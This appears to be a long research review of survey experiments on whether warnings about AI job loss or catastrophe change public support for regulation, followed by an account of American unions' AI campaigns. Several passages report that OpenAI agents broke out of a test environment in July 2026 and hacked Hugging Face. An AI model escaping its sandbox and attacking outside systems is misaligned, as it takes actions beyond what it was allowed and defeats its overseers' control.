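Battiston and colleagues had participants read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the whole economy, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. This treatment is meant to raise worry about jobs across society, though a reader could also conclude that her own job was at risk.

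The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Since 64% of people wanted intervention without reading any statement, the pessimistic one persuaded roughly a fifth of those who would otherwise have said no. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to cite job losses as a reason when they explained their answer in their own words.

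The people who wanted intervention had no clear idea what it should be. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies slightly and by similar amounts. The clearest difference was over robot taxes, which readers of the pessimistic statement favoured more than readers of the optimistic one. Mentioning AI at all may have prompted people to select more policies.

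Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this is one reason politicians have left AI alone. The statements most affected people who had believed the opposite, so the two sides moved closer together. This would discourage a party looking for an issue to energize its own supporters. Even if the pessimistic story worked as well outside a survey, a campaign that reached a third of voters with it would raise support for intervention by only about two points.

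In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, tested whether warnings about AI cause more concern when the predicted date is nearer. Their sample was 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in occupations from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss, or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, the warnings did raise concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

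The only forecast date that significantly raised worry on its own was 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang think people may have found that date more credible. A reader told in March 2024 that AI could replace nurses by 2026 might well have dismissed the whole message.

Each group had about 600 people, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question is between five and six points. An effect like the 6.7 points that Battiston and colleagues found would probably have shown up, but an effect of two or three points would not. The result rules out the idea that a date alone creates a large demand for limits on automation, but smaller effects remain possible.

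### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues doubted that information could convey what AI does, so they had people use it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely or never used them. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the best performers earned a bonus.

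The researchers had predicted that ChatGPT users would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. On average, users were no more likely than other participants to expect AI or a more skilled person to replace them within five years. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see benefits in AI, both for people like them and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

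Surveys of heavy AI users could not show whether using AI changes people's views, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. In this study, chance decided who used AI, and using it reduced support for limits on it. But the participants had already chosen to open an account, so they probably included few convinced opponents of AI.

The users moved left on social policy, becoming more supportive of government training programmes and, though the evidence is weaker, of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. They also placed themselves further left, but they answered that question just after the social policy questions and may have wanted to sound consistent. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that using AI made people think of others who might lose out, which is the sociotropic account.

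Their results differ by group. Among people without a degree, the share who expected to lose their job to someone with better technological skills rose from 6% to 14%, while among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%. The changes in social policy views were concentrated among people without degrees. The share of women worried about this kind of replacement fell from 13% to 7%, and women's support for unemployment benefits fell by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. Men became slightly more worried, and their support rose by about 0.3. In both comparisons, the people who became more worried about themselves also became more supportive of social policy, as self-interest would predict. The groups are small and several of these changes could be due to chance, but they make the average of zero on personal risk weaker evidence against self-interest.

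### Choosing what to ban

In a conjoint experiment, the description of each proposal includes the risk, and people decide how much it matters, even if they don't believe they are at risk themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the type of regulation, while Ehret's *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022) varied an AI system's effect on jobs.

Ehret recruited 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India in 2019. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The descriptions varied at random in seven ways, including whether the algorithm put the respondent and people like them at risk of unemployment, created jobs, discriminated, or collected data without consent. Positive numbers in the table are the percentage-point increase in the likelihood that people chose an algorithm for prohibition when it had that feature.

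| Country | High unemployment risk for people like the respondent | Creates new jobs | Collects data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| Britain | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | no clear effect | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 | no clear effect |
| India | +7 | −7 | +8 | no clear effect |

The Indian figure for unemployment refers to a "somewhat high" risk. The differences between countries are rough estimates, because the samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country and the Indian sample was largely educated urban men. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so the results show which features count against an AI system, not how many people want a ban.

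Job risk mattered in every country, and its effects were large for this kind of research. In four of the five countries, respondents gave new jobs about as much weight as the risk of losing their own, or more. Ehret points out that the new jobs would have gone to society as a whole, while the unemployment would have hit people like the respondent. Someone who cared only about her own job would have given the new jobs little weight unless she hoped to get one. Respondents' skill levels made no difference to how they weighed the economic features.

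Ehret also estimated how people would judge combinations of features. One such algorithm lets users control their data, treats groups equally and is easy to understand, but causes unemployment and creates no jobs. People in Germany were less inclined than average to prohibit it, and people in the other countries were no more inclined than average. No country's respondents were clearly less inclined than average to prohibit an algorithm that did badly on all three ethical points, even if it threatened no jobs and created new ones. If this holds for health insurance, Ruth's union would do better to argue that software refuses patients unfairly than that it eliminates examiners' jobs, and it would be hard to stop an insurer whose software is fair and well explained.

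*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. The survey asked how strictly the government should regulate AI in the workplace under different employment scenarios. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs and brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs were also created. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed answers across the political spectrum, and supporters of the radical right were as sensitive to it as anyone.

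Sacchi and Buzzelli's respondents were more tolerant of layoffs that made a firm richer than of layoffs that gained nothing. This is odd if, as Sacchi and Buzzelli interpret their results, respondents were concerned about how AI's gains and losses are shared, because people with that concern should be angriest when a firm profits from sacking workers. Respondents may have assumed that profits pay for investment or taxes, or they may have thought that job losses need some justification and that profit is one. Either way, they seem to have weighed costs against benefits for the economy, much as Ehret's respondents did.

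Their article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to between 2024 and 2025 in another. Both are earlier than the jump in American workers' worry that Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded in 2026. The article also addresses a progressive audience and presents the findings as an opening for left-wing parties. That does not affect the numbers, but it may explain the emphasis on radical-right voters, whom those parties would like to win back.

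### Why most of the average effects are small

Support for regulation may already be so high that a warning has few people left to persuade, which could explain a null result on a general question. More than four in five British respondents in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey already wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, so no message could raise support by much. High support doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's result, because Americans have long been divided over a basic income and a warning could have moved many of them. In Battiston and colleagues' study, a pessimistic politician raised support by nearly seven points even though it was already at 64%.

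Firm prior beliefs are a better explanation in some cases. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and their results fit that description. But participants in Zhang's earlier experiments changed their beliefs about automation and kept their policy views, so firm beliefs about automation don't explain those results. Similarly, pessimists in Arntz and colleagues' data became less worried about unemployment but still wanted the same policies.

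The treatments may also have been too mild. Experiments tended to find larger effects when they connected AI more directly to the participant's own job. A paragraph with a date in it had no detectable effect on policy views, and news about a broad type of work had a modest one. A figure for the worker's own occupation had a larger effect when it was worse than the worker expected, and videos of AI doing the worker's own task affected support for restrictions. When Ehret told respondents that people like them faced a high risk of unemployment, the effect was 7 to 15 points. The pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers asked about different policies in different years and Zhang's job-specific information is an exception.

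The remaining possibility is that self-interest is weak, but the small effects of general warnings do not show this, because such warnings may never make people feel threatened. Testing self-interest requires a treatment that raises people's sense that their own jobs are at risk, and a question about a policy that would clearly reduce that risk. Golin and Rauh raised the sense of threat but did not ask about restrictions. Haslberger and colleagues asked about limits on AI, but their treatment did not raise the sense of threat on average. Ehret came closest to doing both and found a clear effect.

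This roughly fits Mansfield and Mutz's example of smokers, since a ban on the software that would take your job is as easy to understand as a smoking rule. Self-interest probably contributes much less to the broad majorities for "regulating AI", because respondents have to work out for themselves how that would affect anyone's job. Even in Ehret's experiment, people gave similar weight to jobs for others and, in the European countries, to privacy and bias. Workers who feel threatened may want rules on how AI is used in their own occupation without caring especially about rules for frontier AI. None of these experiments tested whether raising the threat of job loss changes support for safety tests or audits.

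### Results from before 2025

Nearly all of this evidence predates 2025. Ehret did fieldwork in 2019, as did Arntz and colleagues, before most people had used a chatbot. Even Battiston and colleagues finished theirs in late 2024.

The ChatGPT experiment is probably the most dated. Its participants used the tool to polish an email and understand a text, and most found it useful. A worker who watches current software handle a claim from the first form to the final letter may judge her prospects differently. Haslberger and his co-authors think that personal job risk may rise as companies use AI more widely, and that it will become clearer who wins and who loses, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). People could then form views based on self-interest, which was not possible in 2023.

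The results of the information experiments depend on what people believed beforehand, and those beliefs have since changed. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports on a 37-country Pew Research Center survey that found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality. More people already expect job losses, so a warning should change fewer minds now than it did in 2022. Reassurance could correct more people's beliefs, but if the pessimists studied by Arntz and colleagues are a guide, that may do little to change their policy views.

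Growing familiarity with AI could instead strengthen the effects. Heinrich and Witko found strong effects among people who knew about technology, and many more people now know what a language model can do at work. Average effects should be larger today if knowledge allowed those people to recognise their own interests, but not if they were simply different to begin with.

The conjoint results have probably held up best, because they do not depend on how likely people think job loss is. People who in 2019 disliked an algorithm that eliminated jobs and discriminated probably still dislike it. But the weight they give each attribute may have changed, since job loss is now easier to imagine and the choice is less hypothetical.

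Researchers have begun to repeat this work on workers who actually face the threat. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, a conference paper from April 2026, used experiments to study the policy preferences of 6,000 people in AI-exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy. Another paper from that month, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, examined how correcting people's beliefs about their own automation risk affects their economic anxiety and policy views. Repeating Golin and Rauh's treatment in this way, with an added question about restricting AI, would most directly test whether self-interest has grown since 2022.

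## Tests of job messages against catastrophe messages

Campaigners for AI rules disagree about which danger to talk about first. Some warn that AI could kill everyone. Others think most people ignore that warning and are more likely to act on a threat to their work or their children.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared job and catastrophe messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, the campaigners' term for threats to humanity's survival. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

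Job messages did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth of the six.

Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces a choice from people who would otherwise rate every message "very convincing", but it measures only how messages compare with one another. If all 18 messages made participants want to call their senators, or none did, one theme would still rank first and another last. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, so the scores cannot show how many extra people any theme would persuade to act. Participants were also only imagining what would move them.

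With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's score considerably. A mental-health message about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real did very badly. Without it, people would have picked the mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the phrasing, and the consistent scores of the three messages about children support this. But other writers might have produced better messages about extinction.

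The researchers also have an interest in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They regard catastrophic risk as real and want the public to press for rules against it, so they would have wanted extinction messages to do better. But the result supports the kind of campaign they recommend, which is about everyday harms.

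### Why extinction warnings might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors feels unrealistic. The third is that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

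The researchers inferred all three explanations from work on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them on AI. Their own rankings best fit the third. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality, although they too remind people of mass death. Unlike an AI takeover, nuclear war has a precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues make the same point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They argue that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities.

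Message length may be another reason, because the argument that AI could end humanity has several steps and a single sentence leaves most of them out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience that heard the argument at length in a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest shifts among people who knew least about the subject. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and an audience that begins at 50% is hardly typical of the public, but these people did not dismiss talk of extinction.

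### A British trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought funding on Manifund to measure what people do as well as what they say. In its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to show randomly chosen groups different AI harms and record actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. It promised evidence that safety campaigners could use immediately, and warned that the messages might not work outside the experiment.

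In the trial it published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults spent time reading about AI harms before answering. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3% in Battiston and colleagues' study. Much of the gap probably comes from how much people had just read and how easy it was to sign, so neither figure predicts what a campaign would achieve.

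Messages about extinction did badly in both the British and American tests, but job loss came top in the American test and well behind the leader in the British one. One reason is that the American researchers did not test environmental messages. Another may be that Americans were worried about the cost of living, which Trippenbach and colleagues think raised the scores of the job messages. Their focus groups also suggest that job messages may be less effective than the ranking implies. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

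### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face break-in

Both tests predate July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in gave campaigners their first real case of AI systems escaping control.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held before and after the news, in late July and mid-August. Engagious, a message-research firm, ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines gain or lose their support.

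The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. An event may be harder to dismiss than a forecast, such as the dates Menon and Zhang gave for job-threatening AI.

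The script that worked for both sexes and both ideologies began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then told the story of the break-in, moved on to future catastrophes, and finished with proposed rules. Engagious had expected to need the everyday harms first, to earn people's trust before raising catastrophe, but not to need a real incident in between.

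Dial tests are good for editing messages. They showed, for example, that "AI is making people dumber" scored poorly because people who used AI did not think it was happening to them, while "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better. The tests are poor evidence of how the public would respond, because the groups were small and were not random samples. A high dial reading also does not show whether a sentence someone liked changed their mind.

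The comparison between rounds is also weak because the break-in was not the only difference. The second script also changed the "dumber" line and admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Every group heard about jobs and other present harms first, so the tests can't show whether that opening helped. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which it called the "opposition" and judged to be full of weak arguments. Optimists would presumably have written a stronger one.

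### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms it is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

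The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. People worried much more about the immediate harms throughout. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate need not be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that the worries generally reinforce each other.

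Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories weaken concern about present harms. Campaigners deciding whether to lead with jobs also need to know whether stories about present harms weaken concern about extinction, which is what an advocate of extinction warnings fears. Reading headlines in a survey doesn't require people to choose between the two concerns. But a campaign has one advertising budget and a legislature has time for a limited number of hearings, so the two issues can compete for money and time even if readers worry about both.

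### Persuasion, salience and action

A message can persuade people to support a policy, raise the issue's salience (how much they care about it compared with other issues), or get them to act. A message that does one of these may not do the others. For example, if Ruth already supports safety audits for frontier AI, a campaign cannot persuade her on that policy, but it can make her care more about AI than about petrol prices, or get her to call her senator.

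| Test | What it recorded | Which kind of success |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Stated willingness to act |
| Social Change Lab's British trial | Willingness to act, and petition signatures | Action, some of it observed |
| Engagious | Reactions to scripts and to six policies | Persuasion, without a comparison group |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about catastrophe and about immediate harms | None directly, since worry comes before all three |

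The table omits salience, the outcome Trippenbach and colleagues most want to change. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 survey, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues in importance but was rising faster than any other. Another Blue Rose Research survey that month (2026) found that voters were concerned about job losses from AI but did not yet see them as an immediate threat.

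The little evidence on what raises salience points to events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by prominent researchers. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, as the researchers say, and people may have been looking for gossip as much as for policy.

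### Which rules a job message supports

Some of the experiments that described job losses raised support for rules on AI use or for compensation, but none of them measured support for safety tests or audits.

Engagious tested six policies, mostly rules for frontier AI: government testing of AI systems, incident reporting by developers, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

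This suggests that people can support frontier rules without believing in extinction from AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants such rules. It does not show that a message about jobs wins that support, since people may have already favoured the six policies. Although the script began with jobs, none of the six policies would protect jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns on everyday harms to help bring about rules for frontier AI. Their main example is chatbots and suicide, where the remedies could include testing before release, independent audits, developer liability and whistleblower protection. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The reasoning works well for harm to children, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm is faulty and testing could catch the fault. Job loss is different, because software that replaces a worker need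 not be faulty, so a message about job loss leads more naturally to human review or compensation.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to read a job message, a catastrophe message or neither, then asking them separately about human review, retraining and safety tests. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment scheduled for 16 to 27 June 2026, does part of this. It measures views on redistribution and on AI rules separately, but combines the AI rules into one index. It was also due to finish before the July break-in. There seems to be no published randomised comparison of the two appeals conducted since the break-in.

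### Which message to lead with

The case for leading with jobs depends on who would respond. Besides the message test, Trippenbach and colleagues used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to look for groups that both worried about AI and took part in politics. One group, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, uses AI a great deal, mostly holds mid-level office jobs and protests far more than average. Its members were twice as likely as other people to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. Another group, the World Guardians, felt their own jobs were fairly safe but worried about future generations, voted often and signed petitions. A job message could reach the first group through the threat to their own jobs and the second through worry about society.

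The researchers compare AI with environmental politics, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. They call this an analogy, not a prediction. They also concede that public anger may produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, and that opponents could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

With job messages, the equivalent danger is that a legislature funds retraining and leaves frontier developers alone. That would be a reasonable response to the complaint it heard, but campaigners who wanted audits would then have to explain that they were concerned about a different problem.

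Other campaigners think the public has simply not heard enough about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, on a "massive awareness gap". ControlAI is trying to close it by paying online creators to spread its warnings. The group has also persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Legislators can hear a long argument in a private meeting, and the support of a hundred of them may matter more than a low score in a message test. If groups like ControlAI switched to messages about jobs, fewer people would hear the case for frontier rules.

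Choosing messages by polling also raises a question of honesty. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to organisations that poll the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. He compares the likely result to what happened with nuclear power, where he blames exaggerated fears for decades of avoidable air pollution. Ng, a computer scientist whose company teaches AI, has his own stake, and he supports federal preemption of state limits on AI development. His criticism still applies to a campaigner who talks about jobs only because extinction polls badly, but much less to one who is worried about both and says so.

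The script that Engagious recommends covers jobs first and catastrophe later, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that little is lost by mentioning both. A speech or a meeting has time for both, but a petition title or a 15-second video has room for only one, and the choice affects who keeps supporting a bill when it changes. If negotiators drop the clause on human review to save the clause on safety tests, Ruth, who signed up to keep her job, no longer has a reason to support the bill, but someone who signed up out of fear of catastrophe still does.

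## Unions and the alliances they join

A worker can sign a petition for human review of insurance claims, but nobody will tell her when negotiators weaken the clause requiring it. A union employs people to watch for such changes. It can seek the same protection by bargaining for a contract clause, which covers only the people who work under that contract, or by lobbying for a law, which would also cover claims examiners who have no union.

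### Writers and actors

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters and actors went on strike for higher pay, better residuals (payments for the reuse of their work) and protection from AI. That August Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said workers feared that technology would lower their pay and "dehumanize" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023).

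The writers' and actors' strikes both mostly succeeded, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a newsletter article from spring 2026. Studios could have cut writers' pay by having a chatbot produce a rough script and hiring a writer only to rewrite it, which generally pays less than writing one. Under the writers' contract, studios may not use generative AI to replace writers or make writers rewrite AI-generated scripts, though writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees. Actors won control over whether a studio makes a digital replica of them, and a right to payment if it does.

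These are use rules, although no legislature passed them. They restrict what studios do with a model but not what developers build. They bind only the companies that signed, so a firm outside the contract can make a whole series with AI. A studio that signed will still need fewer writers if it makes fewer films.

### Drivers

A robotaxi company usually doesn't employ the drivers it displaces, so those drivers have no contract they could use to stop it. The Teamsters, the union best known for representing truck drivers, have gone to legislatures instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* describes a Massachusetts bill, backed by the union, that would in effect forbid driverless rides by requiring every autonomous vehicle to have a human safety operator who can intervene during the ride. The union's president, Sean O'Brien,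 wants Congress to impose a similar rule on robotaxis.

The Teamsters have had more success delaying autonomous vehicles than getting legislation passed. The Massachusetts bill was still in committee when the Inquirer reported on it in 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has twice vetoed a bill to protect truckers from autonomous vehicles, according to Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’* (2026). Understanding AI reports that union activists have had some success slowing driverless cars in Democratic cities such as Boston.

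The operator requirement is a use rule and a good case for the wording test that separates Yandle's Baptists from his bootleggers. The Massachusetts bill's sponsor, State Senator Paul Feeney, wants rules that keep people "safe and employed". The companies reply that too many people die in crashes to justify keeping human drivers once the technology is safer. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the head of Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, calling trucking "a very dangerous job". A legislator who cared only about safety could let driverless cars operate once they crashed less often than people do. Requiring an operator on every ride also protects the job. The Teamsters may still be sincere about safety, and worried passengers may do more than worried drivers to get the bill a hearing.

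### Teachers

The American Federation of Teachers has joined with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in an academy that trains schoolteachers to use AI (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). The academy is the union's clearest gain on AI, but it only provides a service to members and sets no rules.

Its president, Randi Weingarten, has asked for much more. In September 2026 she said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" and called on policymakers to act, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her concern was catastrophic risk, which most of her union's members need not fear at work. The same month, Weingarten and O'Brien both endorsed a compensation bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona that would tax large technology companies to pay for training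 and a stronger safety net. Their statements appear in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

Some of the unions' opponents recommend compensation too. Rob Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, said in a statement to The Washington Post (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that unions should give up their "Luddite-inspired campaign" and press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers. He may not favour Kelly's way of funding them.

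Teachers can take a mixed position on AI because software that plans lessons and marks essays may save them an evening's work, but a class still needs a teacher in the room. A union that runs an academy with OpenAI may also find it awkward to campaign against the company. But Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who embrace AI face pushback from the rank and file.

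### The AFL-CIO's agenda, its poll and its bill

The AFL-CIO has to find demands that 65 unions can share. In October 2025 it launched the Workers First Initiative, a set of principles that includes openness about the data employers collect and human review of automated decisions, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Bomey reports that the federation is also pressing states to stop AI from making health-care decisions without human oversight. Ruth wants a similar rule, and she would benefit from this one without paying union dues.

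Its California branch planned to support two dozen AI bills in 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 947, would stop employers from making decisions about a worker based solely on an AI prediction. An earlier version failed, so its backers dropped a requirement that employers tell workers before using software to help decide whether to discipline or fire them. The bill would still allow a manager to glance at the software's recommendation and agree with it, because that decision would not be based solely on the prediction.

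Unions can also threaten to withhold campaign work. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California branch, said members would have little motivation to canvass for a presidential candidate who ignored the technology taking their jobs. Newsom was widely expected to run. Shuler estimated that union members and their families cast about a fifth of the votes in the November 2026 elections (Gruenberg 2026, *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress*).

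In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a poll by David Binder Research. *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda* reports that more than 90% of respondents supported most of the Workers First guardrails. The federation paid for the poll and released it to promote the agenda it tested. The results it publicised list protections but no drawbacks, such as slower hiring or higher prices.

Support for particular guardrails is lower. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports 85% support for telling workers when AI monitors them, 79% for human oversight, 78% for sharing AI's profits with workers and 72% for giving workers a voice in how employers use it. In the federation's release, 94% say workers should know if AI monitors them. The release draws on several surveys, some of workers and some of voters, which may explain the difference.

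AI safeguards also commonly get this much support. In October 2026 Inquire, a Republican polling firm, tested ten AI safety measures on likely voters in Iowa and Ohio, and each had at least 73% support in both states. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 86% wanted the government to test AI systems before release. The AFL-CIO's poll is good evidence that the public likes the federation's proposals, but not that people prefer them to a frontier rule.

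Only 7% of employed respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them, and 70% said it had not. Unions were the only institution that more people trusted than distrusted, by a margin of 26 points, though this is also the result the federation had most reason to want. It might matter to legislators because it suggests that a union's endorsement could carry weight with voters who trust neither party.

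In spring 2026, Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about workers and automation, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted. By late October, the federation said it was writing its own AI bill, Stanciuc reports.

The federation and its allies' existing demands are the best guide to the contents. On 10 November Shuler called for "humans in control", no "robot bosses" or "spying bosses", protection of civil rights, and a share for workers of the wealth AI creates. On 30 November the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute published proposals on collective bargaining over AI, after an earlier paper on unemployment insurance. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, unions have already bargained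 for limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and stronger bargaining rights would let more workers do the same.

All this points towards compensation and rules on how AI is used. A government stake in AI companies, which would share their profits with the public, seems unlikely to appear. Shuler told Semafor that this had not been the federation's vision. The AI bill will also have to compete for the unions' attention. Shuler's top priority for the new Congress was the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organise a union, alongside a higher minimum wage.

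### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the teachers' federation and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the progressive group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the declaration as 34 principles under five themes. Three of the themes call for people to stay in control of AI, for power not to be concentrated in a few hands, and for companies to be accountable for what they build. The other two are the human experience and personal freedom.

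The Future of Life Institute, a well-funded group that works on the risks of powerful technologies, helped bring them together. In 2023 it had organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Max Tegmark, its founder and chair, told AFP that a few companies were in a "race to replace" people and wanted to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job".

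That sentence holds the coalition together because it lets people who fear unemployment and people who fear losing control of AI oppose the same product. It is true, but AI can take many jobs without being superintelligent. A robotaxi only has to drive, so the Teamsters would still want safety operators even if governments banned superintelligence.

AFP names three of the demands: a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, mandatory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. It does not report which signers pressed for which demand, but their interests suggest an answer. Actors gain from labels, because audiences can object to a synthetic performer only if they know it is synthetic. The ban on personhood relates to religious beliefs about what sets humans apart. Executive liability would suit Public Citizen, which campaigns against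 corporate abuses, and the safety organisers, since it could cover a catastrophe as well as a dangerous chatbot. It would do the least for workers whose employers buy software that works as advertised.

Signing required little of the partners, because none of them had to say which principles they would give up in a negotiation. The teachers' federation could therefore endorse 34 principles while running an academy with two of the leading AI developers. The institute had launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states earlier that month, so the safety organisers contributed money as well as their signatures.

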